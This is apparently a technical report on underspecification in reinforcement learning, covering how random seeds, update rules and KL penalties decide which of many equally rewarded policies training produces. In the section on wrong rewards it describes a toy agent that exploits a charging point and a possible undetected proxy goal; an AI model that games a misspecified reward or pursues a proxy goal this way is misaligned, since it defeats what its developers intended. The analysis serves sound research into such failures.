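# Which unmeasured properties an optimiser settles on among policies with equal training reward

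## What a training reward leaves undetermined

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings return a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-reward actions more frequent. The rule the system uses to choose actions is called its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

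Developers mostly judge a trained policy by its average reward. Two policies with the same average reward can still differ in what they do in situations that never came up in training, how easily a small disturbance disrupts them, which parts of their input they depend on, and perhaps what goal they pursue. Training produces only one of them, so something other than the reward determines which one. Research on this question draws equally on reinforcement learning and supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples and many different networks reach the same error.

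### Equally rewarded policies

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state and action. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. To score it, run it from the starting state and add up the rewards, counting the first in full and multiplying a reward t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies a little below 1. The average of this sum over all the chance involved is the expected return, V(π). If V* is the highest expected return that any policy can reach, the near-optimal policies at tolerance ε are

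{π : V* − V(π) ≤ ε}.

In practice ε is always above zero. A training run estimates V(π) from a limited number of episodes, so it cannot distinguish two policies whose returns differ by less than the noise in the estimate.

A toy example shows how large this set can be. An agent starts in the bottom-left square of a three-by-three grid and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step; a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the top-right square, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 0.9³ = 0.729, which the agent earns by arriving in four moves. A deterministic policy assigns one of four moves to each of the eight other squares, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such policies. Six routes take four moves. Each route fixes the move on four squares and leaves it open on the other four, which the agent never enters, so 6 × 4⁴ = 1,536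 policies earn exactly the maximum. If ε is raised to 0.15, the set also includes policies that take six moves, which return 0.59.

Two families of training method recur in this research. Policy-gradient methods let the policy act and then raise the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected. Evolution strategies make many copies of the weights, add random noise to each, measure each copy's return, and move the weights towards the copies that scored well. Both depend on chance, through the initial weights and whatever the method samples during training. A random seed is a number that fixes these chance elements so that anyone can repeat a run. Changing only the seed is the easiest way to draw another policy from the near-optimal set.

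### Four kinds of tie

The 1,536 policies on the grid do not all tie for the same reason, and different reasons call for different evidence.

Some policies with equal reward take different routes. One goes right twice and then up twice, while another goes up twice and then right twice. They act differently on squares they visit, so anyone who watches one episode of each can see the difference. If a vase stood halfway up the left-hand edge and the reward didn't depend on it, the second policy would knock it over in every episode without lowering its score.

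Other policies with equal training reward differ only in places they never reach during training. Suppose two policies both go right, right, up, up from the usual start, but in the top-left corner one moves right, towards the goal, and the other pushes against the wall for ever. No training episode reaches that corner, so their training returns are identical. If an episode starts there, the first policy earns 0.9 and the second earns nothing. Of the 1,536 policies that are optimal from the usual start, only 16 are optimal from every square of the grid. The corner is a distinguishing input, a situation in which equally rewarded policies behave differently or earn different reward. A change that introduces such situations is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those that come later. A policy stored as a lookup table would keep its initial entry for the corner,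 but a neural network's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from what it learned on the other squares.

Two policies can also choose the same action on every square but compute it differently. Suppose the input contains the agent's column number and a sensor reading for a wall on the right. In a three-column grid, "go right as far as column three, then up" and "go right as far as the wall, then up" produce the same actions. If a fourth column is added on the right and the goal stays where it was, the policy that uses the wall sensor passes underneath the goal and gets stuck in the far corner. A proxy goal that coincides with the intended goal in training but may differ from it elsewhere can go undetected in the same way. This case belongs under either internals or unvisited states, depending on whether the wider grid counts as part of the environment, which is a matter of convention.

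Lastly, two networks can have different weights and compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output for any input. A layer of 100 units allows more than 10¹⁵⁷ such reorderings, so a count of weight settings vastly overstates the number of distinct policies. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out also leaves the function unchanged. No test of behaviour can detect this rescaling, but it can still matter, because the same random noise or further training will affect the original and rescaled networks differently.

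### When the reward itself is wrong

In all of these ties, the policy the designer wanted is among the top scorers. In other cases it is not. Suppose a charging point on the square to the right of the start gives a reward of 0.1 for every step that ends there. An agent that moves onto it and stays there gets a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, while an agent that goes on to the goal, as intended, gets at most 0.829. There is no tie to break, and a better optimiser makes the unwanted behaviour more certain.

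D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) draw the same distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, the starting point for most later research on the subject. They call it a structural failure when the best-scoring model is necessarily a bad one. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse.

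They also suggest telling the two faults apart by retraining the model several times and comparing the results. Identically trained models should all show the same defect if the structure of the problem is to blame, but they should differ if the training left the matter open. Differing results are good evidence that several solutions tie on training reward. Uniform failure is harder to interpret, because an optimiser can have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. If that bias is strong enough, every run reaches a similar solution even when many different ones would score as well.

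### Underspecification and the Rashomon effect

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well only on the examples it was trained on, because these predictors also do well on new examples from the same source. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a set of policies that still earn equal reward on new episodes in the same environment.

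The simplest example in "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not the separate values of β and D. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. Under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second. The pair of values that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

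Large networks show the same pattern, though nobody can write down their set of solutions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies labelled an average of 75.9% of the held-out photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the clean photographs did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones. Even on the clean photographs, where their accuracy was nearly equal, two copies gave different labels 16% of the time.

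They also tested for stereotypes. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five 20 times, with different random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. They then measured whether a model rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and correlated that gap with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and had little to do with their accuracy. A model could do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype, and how much it relied on it depended a good deal on the seed.

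The statistician Leo Breiman described a version of this in 2001. He observed that many different models fit the same data equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) distinguish three related terms. The Rashomon set is the set of models of a given class whose loss lies below a threshold. Predictive multiplicity means that some of these models contradict each other on ordinary data. Underspecification, as they use the word, means that models do equally well on ordinary data but differ under a distribution shift. They trained networks to answer questions about pictures and obtained three that gave identical answers to most questions while relying on different parts of the image.

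They also propose measuring the degree of underspecification as the volume of the largest group of models that all have low training and validation error and almost always disagree with one another on shifted data, divided by the volume of the whole model class. This is a helpful way to picture underspecification, but the definition is too strict, at least for the yes-or-no labels for which they state it. At least two of any three models must agree on any given input, so no group of three can satisfy the last condition.

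Nobody can compute the full Rashomon set of a large network. Retraining gives the empirical Rashomon set, a term that *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses for the near-best models that a particular training procedure actually reaches. The paper examines how many of these models there are, how far their predictions differ, and how far they rely on different features. Reinforcement learning also requires a way to compare whole courses of action, and *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) uses occupancy measures, the discounted frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If a property varies widely across seeds, that proves the objective left it open. Little variation is weaker evidence that the objective determined the property, because the training procedure may reach only a narrow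 part of the full set.

### How far equally good models can differ

Among recent results, certified robustness shows the widest spread. An image classifier is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that no change of up to ε in any pixel alters the label. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran the program on 100 test images per network. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points across the networks. At ε = 0.007, the share of images certified robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

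The spread in pass rates makes the networks look more different than they are. The average share of images certified as robust falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to roughly 0.001 of pixel change, a seventh of the tolerance tested. The networks differ moderately in how much disturbance they withstand, but their pass rates differ greatly because the

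 test was set where the pass rate falls most steeply. An image without a proof is also not necessarily a failure, since the program gave up on an image after five minutes. On a harder task, finding frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, accuracy varied by 0.198 points and certified robustness by 4.9 to 11.8, depending on ε. In that task, a network's result on one half of the test images sometimes predicted its result on the other half poorly, with a correlation as low as 0.31, so some of the spread must come from the choice of images. Even after allowing for all of this, a considerable difference remains between networks that their developer would have called interchangeable.

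The closest study on policies is *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* by Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025). Their agent is a taxi on a grid that must complete five passenger jobs before its fuel runs out. They computed an optimal policy, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate it. Because passengers appear at random, watching the taxis drive could not show that two policies behave identically, so they used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and every probability of moving between them. By this standard, 82 of the 100 policies were identical, and all 82 were certain to complete the five jobs.

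For each of the 82 policies, Gross and colleagues ranked the ten input features by how strongly a small change in each affected the network's output. Many of the policies had different rankings. The differences look slight in the cases they list. Fuel comes second for some policies and third for others, and the order of the passenger's coordinates varies near the bottom. They then took five policies with different rankings and required them to complete more jobs. The table gives each policy's probability of completing them all.

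| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

With seven jobs, one policy never fails and two always fail, although nothing in the five-job task could have distinguished them. This does not show that the feature rankings caused the divergence. A sixth job puts the taxi in states that the five-job task never reaches, and the five policies may already have differed there. Gross and colleagues leave the relationship between rankings and failures to future work. All 100 policies also learned by imitation from the same data. Policies that learn from reward gather their own experience, so different seeds can also make them diverge by changing the data they learn from.

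### Properties that vary little

Some properties vary little between seeds. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of seven to eight billion parameters on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. They varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from none to all. The models first learned to imitate given answers. Some runs then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer over a rejected one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several sampled answers to one prompt, or both. Among the answers that matched either party's majority, the agreement score is the share that matched the Democratic one. The typical standard deviation of this score across three seeds was between 0.012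 and 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seeds changed the order of the data, the initial values of the trainable weights and the sampling in GRPO. Changing the mixture of opinions in the data, by contrast, could move one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99.

So the data determined these models' politics, and chance contributed little. But every run of a given model began from the same pretrained weights, and paraphrases of the test questions had appeared in training. Agreement on those questions is close to what the training signal measured, so one would expect it to vary little between runs. The training method also made some difference. On two of the three models, the spread was 0.064 when GRPO followed imitation, compared with 0.023 and 0.012 when DPO did, perhaps because GRPO uses answers sampled from the model being trained.

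Models with matching scores can also differ in other unmeasured ways. Liu and colleagues compared models that ended up favouring Democratic answers by different training paths, and partly undid the last stage of training in each. This flipped about 1% of the answers where the first stage had already leaned Democratic and 59% where it had leaned Republican. The difference came from the models' training history rather than from random seeds.

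The other piece of counter-evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained from five random seeds at each of several sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For next-word probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is the sum of p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)) over all words s. It is zero when p and q are equal, and about 0.51 (in natural logarithms) when p is a fair coin and q is a coin that comes up heads nine times in ten.

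Models trained from different seeds all gave nearly uniform predictions for the first 16 steps. Up to about step 256 they became much more alike, as each learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart, just as they began to use context. They then slowly converged again, faster in the larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. Prediction error fell steadily throughout, even while the models were becoming less alike. On rare words, the models ended up further apart than they had been before training. The largest model here is tiny by current standards, so extending the trend with size to larger models is extrapolation.

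There is reason to expect convergence in next-word prediction, but not to count on it under a reward. Prediction error has a single minimum for each context, the true distribution of next words, so models that fitted it perfectly would agree on every context in the text. More than one policy can maximise expected return. On the three-by-three grid, 1,536 deterministic policies achieve exactly the maximum return, and the return does not push any of them towards another, however long training continues.

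## How the update rule chooses among equally rewarded actions

The update rule, the formula that turns rewards into changes in the weights, partly determines which of several equally rewarded policies training produces. This effect appears even in a problem with one state and three actions.

### Two good actions and a bad one

An agent at a junction can turn left, turn right or wait, and then the episode ends. Either turn earns a reward of 1 and waiting earns 0. At first the agent turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.25 and waits with probability 0.25. Every policy that never waits earns the maximum, however it divides its choices between left and right.

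The agent has a softmax policy. Each action a has an adjustable number θ(a), its logit, and the probability π(a) is exp(θ(a)) divided by Z, the sum of the exponentials of all three logits. Logits of ln 2, 0 and 0 give the starting probabilities. The derivation below is the report's own. It begins from the softmax gradient formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), which for a single state becomes

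dθ(a)/dt = π(a) × (r(a) − V).

Here r(a) is the action's reward, V is the policy's current average reward, and t is training time, treated as continuous. The difference r(a) − V is the action's advantage.

V equals 1 − π(wait), so both turns have the same advantage, π(wait). Their logits still rise at different rates, because the formula multiplies the advantage by how often the policy takes the action. To see where this leads, differentiate exp(−θ(left)) with respect to time. The result is −exp(−θ(left)) × π(left) × π(wait), which simplifies to −π(wait)/Z. The same calculation for the right turn gives the same answer, so the difference

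exp(−θ(right)) − exp(−θ(left))

never changes. It starts at 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Since exp(−θ(left)) is always positive, exp(−θ(right)) stays above 1/2, and the logit for turning right can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. The three logits always add up to ln 2, so as the logit for waiting falls without limit, another has to rise without limit, and only the one for turning left can. The agent ends up always turning left.

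The success rate reaches 99% at about t = 60, when the agent turns left 85% of the time and right 14%, but the probability of turning left does not reach 99% until about t = 20,000. With a step size of 0.1, these times correspond to roughly 600 and 200,000 updates. A developer who stops training when the reward curve flattens therefore gets a policy that still uses both turns. Continuing until the policy is almost deterministic increases the reward by less than one percentage point.

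Natural policy gradient corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the policy's probabilities. Its update, described in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of the step size times the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Both turns have the same value, so left stays twice as likely as right. As the probability of waiting falls towards zero, the policy approaches 2/3 left and 1/3 right.

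Müller and Cayci (2024) prove a general version of this in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They assume a separate logit for every action in every state, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Natural policy gradient then converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. At the junction, the 2/3–1/3 split has a divergence of 0.29 from the starting policy, compared with 0.35 for an even split and 0.69 for always turning left.

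A third rule adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), is highest when all actions are equally likely. If the bonus has weight τ, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), regardless of the starting policy. The two turns have equal reward, so they are equally likely at every value of τ. If τ shrinks to zero slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the best one for the current τ, the policy ends up choosing each turn with probability 1/2.

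| Update rule | What it preserves | Final left | Final right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact softmax policy gradient | the difference between exp(−θ) for the two turns | 1 | 0 |
| Natural policy gradient | the ratio of the two probabilities | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Entropy bonus shrunk to zero | nothing from the start | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three earn the maximum return in the limit. A convergence proof can easily leave out how they differ. For example, when several actions are best, the argument in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) tracks only their combined probability. The paper also includes an example of how much the starting probabilities matter when there is no tie. When the best of three actions started at 0.05 and another at 0.01, exact softmax policy gradient came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two probabilities were swapped, it first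 moved towards a suboptimal action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it.

### How strong the preference for high entropy is

The derivations above assume that the agent knows the value of each action. An actor-critic method has to estimate it. Its critic learns how much return each action leads to, and its actor changes the policy accordingly. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) proves that a simple method of this kind favours policies that keep all the optimal actions available.

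The setting has k actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and finitely many states, each described by a list of features. The average reward and the average next state must both be linear functions of the features. The logits are also linear in the features, and all weights start at zero, so the agent begins by choosing every action equally often. At least one optimal policy must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent learns from a single run, with no resets and no bonus for exploring.

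Let π̄ be the policy that chooses evenly among the optimal actions in each state. With high probability, every policy πᵢ along the training path satisfies

KL(π̄, πᵢ) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²,

where the divergence is an average over the states that π̄ visits. The proof treats each actor step as a move that lowers this divergence in proportion to how far the current policy falls short of the optimum, apart from an error term. The starting divergence is at most ln k, because the starting policy is uniform, and the rest of the bound covers the errors. A policy that gave up one of the optimal actions entirely would have infinite divergence, so the bound rules that out.

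The bound rules out little else. With four actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 101. If every state has two optimal actions, one of them could fall to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹ in every state without violating the inequality. Müller and Cayci's result is sharper because it identifies the limit, but it assumes exact gradients. The preference for high entropy also depends on the uniform start. With one logit per state and action, Hu and colleagues' actor step is the same as natural policy gradient, which preserves the initial ratio at the junction. Ordinary softmax policy gradient does not preserve this ratio, and the divergence from an even split grows without limit.

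### When every sample earns the same reward

An exact gradient averages over every action the policy might take, but a real run estimates it from a few samples. The effect of equal rewards on that estimate depends on the baseline, a reference value that many methods subtract from each reward before they update the policy. In GRPO, the baseline is the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, and the method divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get each answer's advantage. If all the answers in a group of eight are correct, each has an advantage of zero, so this prompt's rewards don't change how the policy divides its probability among correct answers. Updates from other prompts still can, as can any penalty in the objective.

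REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, has no baseline in its basic form. Suppose the agent at the junction no longer waits, and turns left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3. With a step size of 0.1, each left turn widens the gap between the two logits by 0.067, and each right turn narrows it by 0.133. Left turns are twice as common, so the changes cancel on average, but in any single run the gap drifts at random. The drift slows when one action is close to certain, because the other is rarely sampled and each further sample of the common one barely changes the gap. A long run therefore spends most of its time with one action close to certain, and which action depends partly on the seed. Scoring success 0 and failure −1 would preserve the ranking of policies but eliminate this drift, since REINFORCE multiplies each step by the reward.

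*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a model samples a group of three answers and earns a reward for each one that agrees with the majority. When all three answers agree, REINFORCE updates the policy, but GRPO and a plain mean baseline do not. Over many groups, all three methods still push the policy in the same direction on average, because the methods with a baseline learn from the groups that split two to one. The push is systematic rather than random because the reward favours whichever answer is already more common.

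GRPO can also break a tie before every answer is correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated a policy choosing among tokens (the units of text a language model produces), three of which were equally correct. Even when those three began equally likely, one came to dominate within 300 steps of GRPO, in runs with five different seeds. All correct samples in a group have the same advantage, so a token that happens to be sampled more often gets a larger total push, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. Tokens that became too rare to be sampled could no longer recover.

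The same feedback occurs at the junction, but without the noise. The gap between the logits for left and right grows at a rate of (π(left) − π(right)) × π(wait), so if either action has a lead, that lead grows as long as some failures remain. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the lead growing for longer. In a group of eight answers with one wrong, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.125 before the division and 0.38 after it.

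When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group and the computation is wasted. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two newer methods that address this. DAPO detects such groups and resamples them. RL-ZVP gives their answers non-zero advantages based on the policy's entropy at each token, so entropy rather than reward determines which of the equally rewarded answers the update favours.

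In language models, the loss of variety appears as entropy collapse, in which the policy concentrates on fewer and fewer outputs. One measure of the harm is pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that GRPO can lower pass@K relative to the base model while raising single-answer accuracy. The reward measures single-answer accuracy, so the drop in pass@K can go unnoticed during training.

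### Common and rare reasoning paths

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a chain of reasoning as a path through L layers of statements, where each statement leads to a few likely next statements and some very unlikely ones. A path is easy if every step is likely, and hard if any step is very unlikely. For example, comparing digits from left to right is enough to decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, but comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 requires doing the sums first.

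The theorem covers REINFORCE, PPO (a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy) and GRPO without a KL penalty. It assumes that the base model has learned the step probabilities exactly, that the logits come from a table, and that training uses expected gradients and accurate advantages. Under these assumptions, enough updates push the probability of every valid hard path below any chosen threshold. The model then almost always fails on questions that require a hard path, including those it could sometimes solve before training. The number of updates in the theorem grows like Mᴸ, where M is roughly the number of likely next statements at each step.

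Bu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with four layers of two statements. The table gives the percentage of sampled paths of each type on the training task.

| Method | Valid easy | Valid hard | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Rejecting easy questions | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 |

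Rejecting easy questions and adding a KL penalty both kept the ratio of hard to easy paths at about 0.35, close to the base model's 0.37, but about a third of the paths were still invalid under both methods. REINFORCE also reduced the share of valid paths from about 21% to 2.4% on a second task that shared some of the intermediate statements but earned no reward.

The theorem does not deal only with equally rewarded paths, because it assumes that a path's chance of being correct on a random question is proportional to its likelihood under the base model. In the simulation, the easy path for the trained task was correct on 73% of questions and the best hard path on 13%. The policy's input is only the current statement, so it cannot restrict the hard path to the questions that need it, and a policy that maximises average reward should favour the easy one. Part of the argument still applies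 when both paths are correct. The proof finds two differences between the updates for an easy and a hard step, one due to their advantages and one due to their current probabilities. Equal advantages would remove only the first, so the more likely step would still gain more, as it does at the junction. Bu and colleagues caution against applying the theorem directly to large models.

### Starting states that training leaves out

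The agent visits every state in the junction, so the junction cannot show how an update rule affects behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) study this effect in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, using a standard problem from control theory. The state x is a list of D numbers. The policy is a matrix K, and the control is Kx. The next state is Ax + BKx, where A and B describe the system. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the states over H steps, so the aim is to bring the state to zero. The cost has no term for the controls, and the controller can push the state in any direction.

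The starting states used in training do not cover all D directions. A controller has the lowest possible training cost exactly when it sends each of these states to zero in one step. Its actions in the remaining directions do not affect this cost, so infinitely many controllers tie.

Which of the equally rewarded controllers policy gradient reaches depends on the states visited during training. K starts at zero, so at first the controller does nothing and the system's own dynamics move the state. Each update tends to improve control of every state on the resulting path. The final controller sends the training states straight to zero without visiting the others, but it retains what it learned about controlling them earlier in training.

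How well the learned controller handles new starting states therefore depends on how widely the system moves the state during training. Razin and colleagues prove that the controller applies no control to a state perpendicular to every state visited in training. If A leaves the state where it is and B is the identity, training visits only the directions it started in, and in all other directions the learned controller does no better than one that applies no control there. If A instead moves the state from one axis to the next, a single starting state leads through every direction. With a suitable step size, the error on directions missing from the training starting states is then at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² of the error with no control in those directions. For D = 5, that bound is 64% when H = 5 and under 3% when H = 45.

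For a random A, they prove that one update reduces the error on average, but the guaranteed reduction is tiny. At D = H = 5, it is about 1.5 parts in 100 billion with the largest step size the theorem allows. Their experiments at that size, with 20 random seeds, showed substantial improvement, so the theorem greatly understates the effect.

When A moves the state from axis to axis, policy gradient does not find the solution with the smallest weights, which here is the one that ignores unseen directions. In supervised learning, by contrast, gradient descent from zero is well known to find the smallest-weight solution to linear regression.

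Razin and colleagues then trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to steer a simulated quadcopter. An untrained network applies almost no control, so both systems fall at first and training covers low positions. The trained networks handled new starting positions below the training ones almost perfectly. Good performance from the training positions did not guarantee this, because the researchers also produced networks that did well from those positions and badly from the new ones by changing the training objective. These experiments computed gradients through a known simulator, and they leave gradients estimated from samples to future work.

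### A tie in value learning

Q-learning chooses actions using Q(s, a), its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. It learns this estimate by reducing the squared gap between Q(s, a) and a target, the reward plus γ times the highest Q in the next state. The residual-gradient version follows the true gradient of this loss. The semi-gradient version, which is more common in practice, treats the target as fixed during each step.

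Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning*, constructed an example with one weight for each of two actions and only two recorded transitions. Two settings of the weights bring the loss to exactly zero, but they lead to opposite actions. In one run, the residual-gradient version settled at one of these solutions. When Yin and colleagues switched the run to the semi-gradient version, the loss rose and then fell as the weights moved to the other solution. At the first solution, increasing one of the weights by 1 raises the prediction by 0.1 but the target by 0.145, so the semi-gradient update makes a small error in that weight larger. The same thing happened with a network of 100 neurons.

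In this example, the semi-gradient version moved to a better solution. The one it moved away from has positive values, although every reward is −0.1, and it fitted the data only because they covered just two of the six possible transitions.

### From tables of logits to large networks

Most of these proofs use a separate logit for each action or logits that are linear in fixed features. In a large network all the logits depend on shared weights, and this can reverse the outcome. Suppose the policy at the junction has the same starting probabilities, but the logit for turning left responds half as strongly to its weight: θ(left) = w(left)/2. The factor of a half enters once in the gradient and again when the weight changes the logit, so the logit moves a quarter as fast. The quantity 4exp(−θ(left)) − exp(−θ(right)) now stays constant at its starting value of 1. The logit for turning left therefore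 cannot exceed ln 4, and the agent ends up always turning right, although it began twice as likely to turn left. Natural policy gradient corrects for this scaling and still ends at 2/3 and 1/3. But the exact correction uses a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is impractical for a network with billions of weights.

Exact gradients are the other major idealisation. Language-model training estimates gradients from a handful of samples per prompt and often limits how far an update can go. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that some policy-gradient variants preserve entropy while others lose it quickly, and that small implementation details can cause entropy to collapse even in methods that should preserve it in theory. Several of the variants, including GRPO, have equivalent gradients when the samples come from the current policy, but not once the policy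 has moved away from the one that produced them. Predicting which of several equally rewarded answers a large model will come to prefer therefore takes more than the name of the training method. It also requires the model's starting probabilities, which in a language model come from pretraining and are far from uniform.

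## How the starting model shapes the result

How much reinforcement learning changes the base model's preferences among correct answers depends on the training method. In theory, one common method preserves them exactly.

### What a KL penalty preserves

A reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) set out the usual objective in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. For a single prompt, and with a penalty of weight β, training maximises

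Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π_base),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. The marginal value of probability, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. For any two answers a and b, it follows that

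π(a)/π(b) = π_base(a)/π_base(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If a and b earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, so their ratio is the same as in the base model for any β. At the junction, training with β = 0.5 changes the probabilities from 50% left, 25% right and 25% waiting to 64%, 32% and 4%. As β shrinks, the probability of waiting approaches 0 and the split between left and right approaches 2/3 to 1/3, the same as under natural policy gradient. An entropy bonus is the same penalty with a uniform policy in place of the base model, which is why it led to an even split.

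The formula also limits how much a reward can raise the probability of a rare answer. With β = 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the base model answers correctly once in a million attempts, the best penalised policy answers correctly only about 2% of the time.

All of this describes the optimum on the training prompts for a policy that can assign any probabilities to its responses. A network that shares its weights across prompts may not reach that optimum, and the penalty does not apply to prompts outside the training set.

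### RL's Razor

As the weight β on the KL penalty approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model's distribution restricted to the best-scoring answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains on answers sampled from the current policy, tends towards this solution even without the penalty. They claim that, among the many ways to solve a new task, it tends to find those closest in KL divergence to the original model.

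Their proof covers a single prompt with finitely many answers and a reward of 0 or 1. It begins with filtering. Sample answers from a policy p and throw away the wrong ones, and the rest follow p's distribution given that the answer is correct. No other distribution over correct answers is closer to p. For any such distribution q,

KL(q, p) = KL(q, p given correct) − ln p(correct).

The last term does not depend on q, and the other is zero only when q is the filtered distribution.

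The policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each sampled answer's log-probability by the answer's reward, so answers with a reward of 0 contribute nothing. Each update is therefore a step towards fitting the filtered distribution. Training alternates between filtering the current policy's answers and fitting the policy to those that remain.

Shenfeld and colleagues then apply known results on alternating projections. They assume that the available policies form an exponential family (such as softmax policies with logits linear in the weights), that this family contains an optimal policy, and that each fit is exact. Under these assumptions, the policy converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL(π, π_base). Inexact fits lead to the same limit if their errors have a finite sum.

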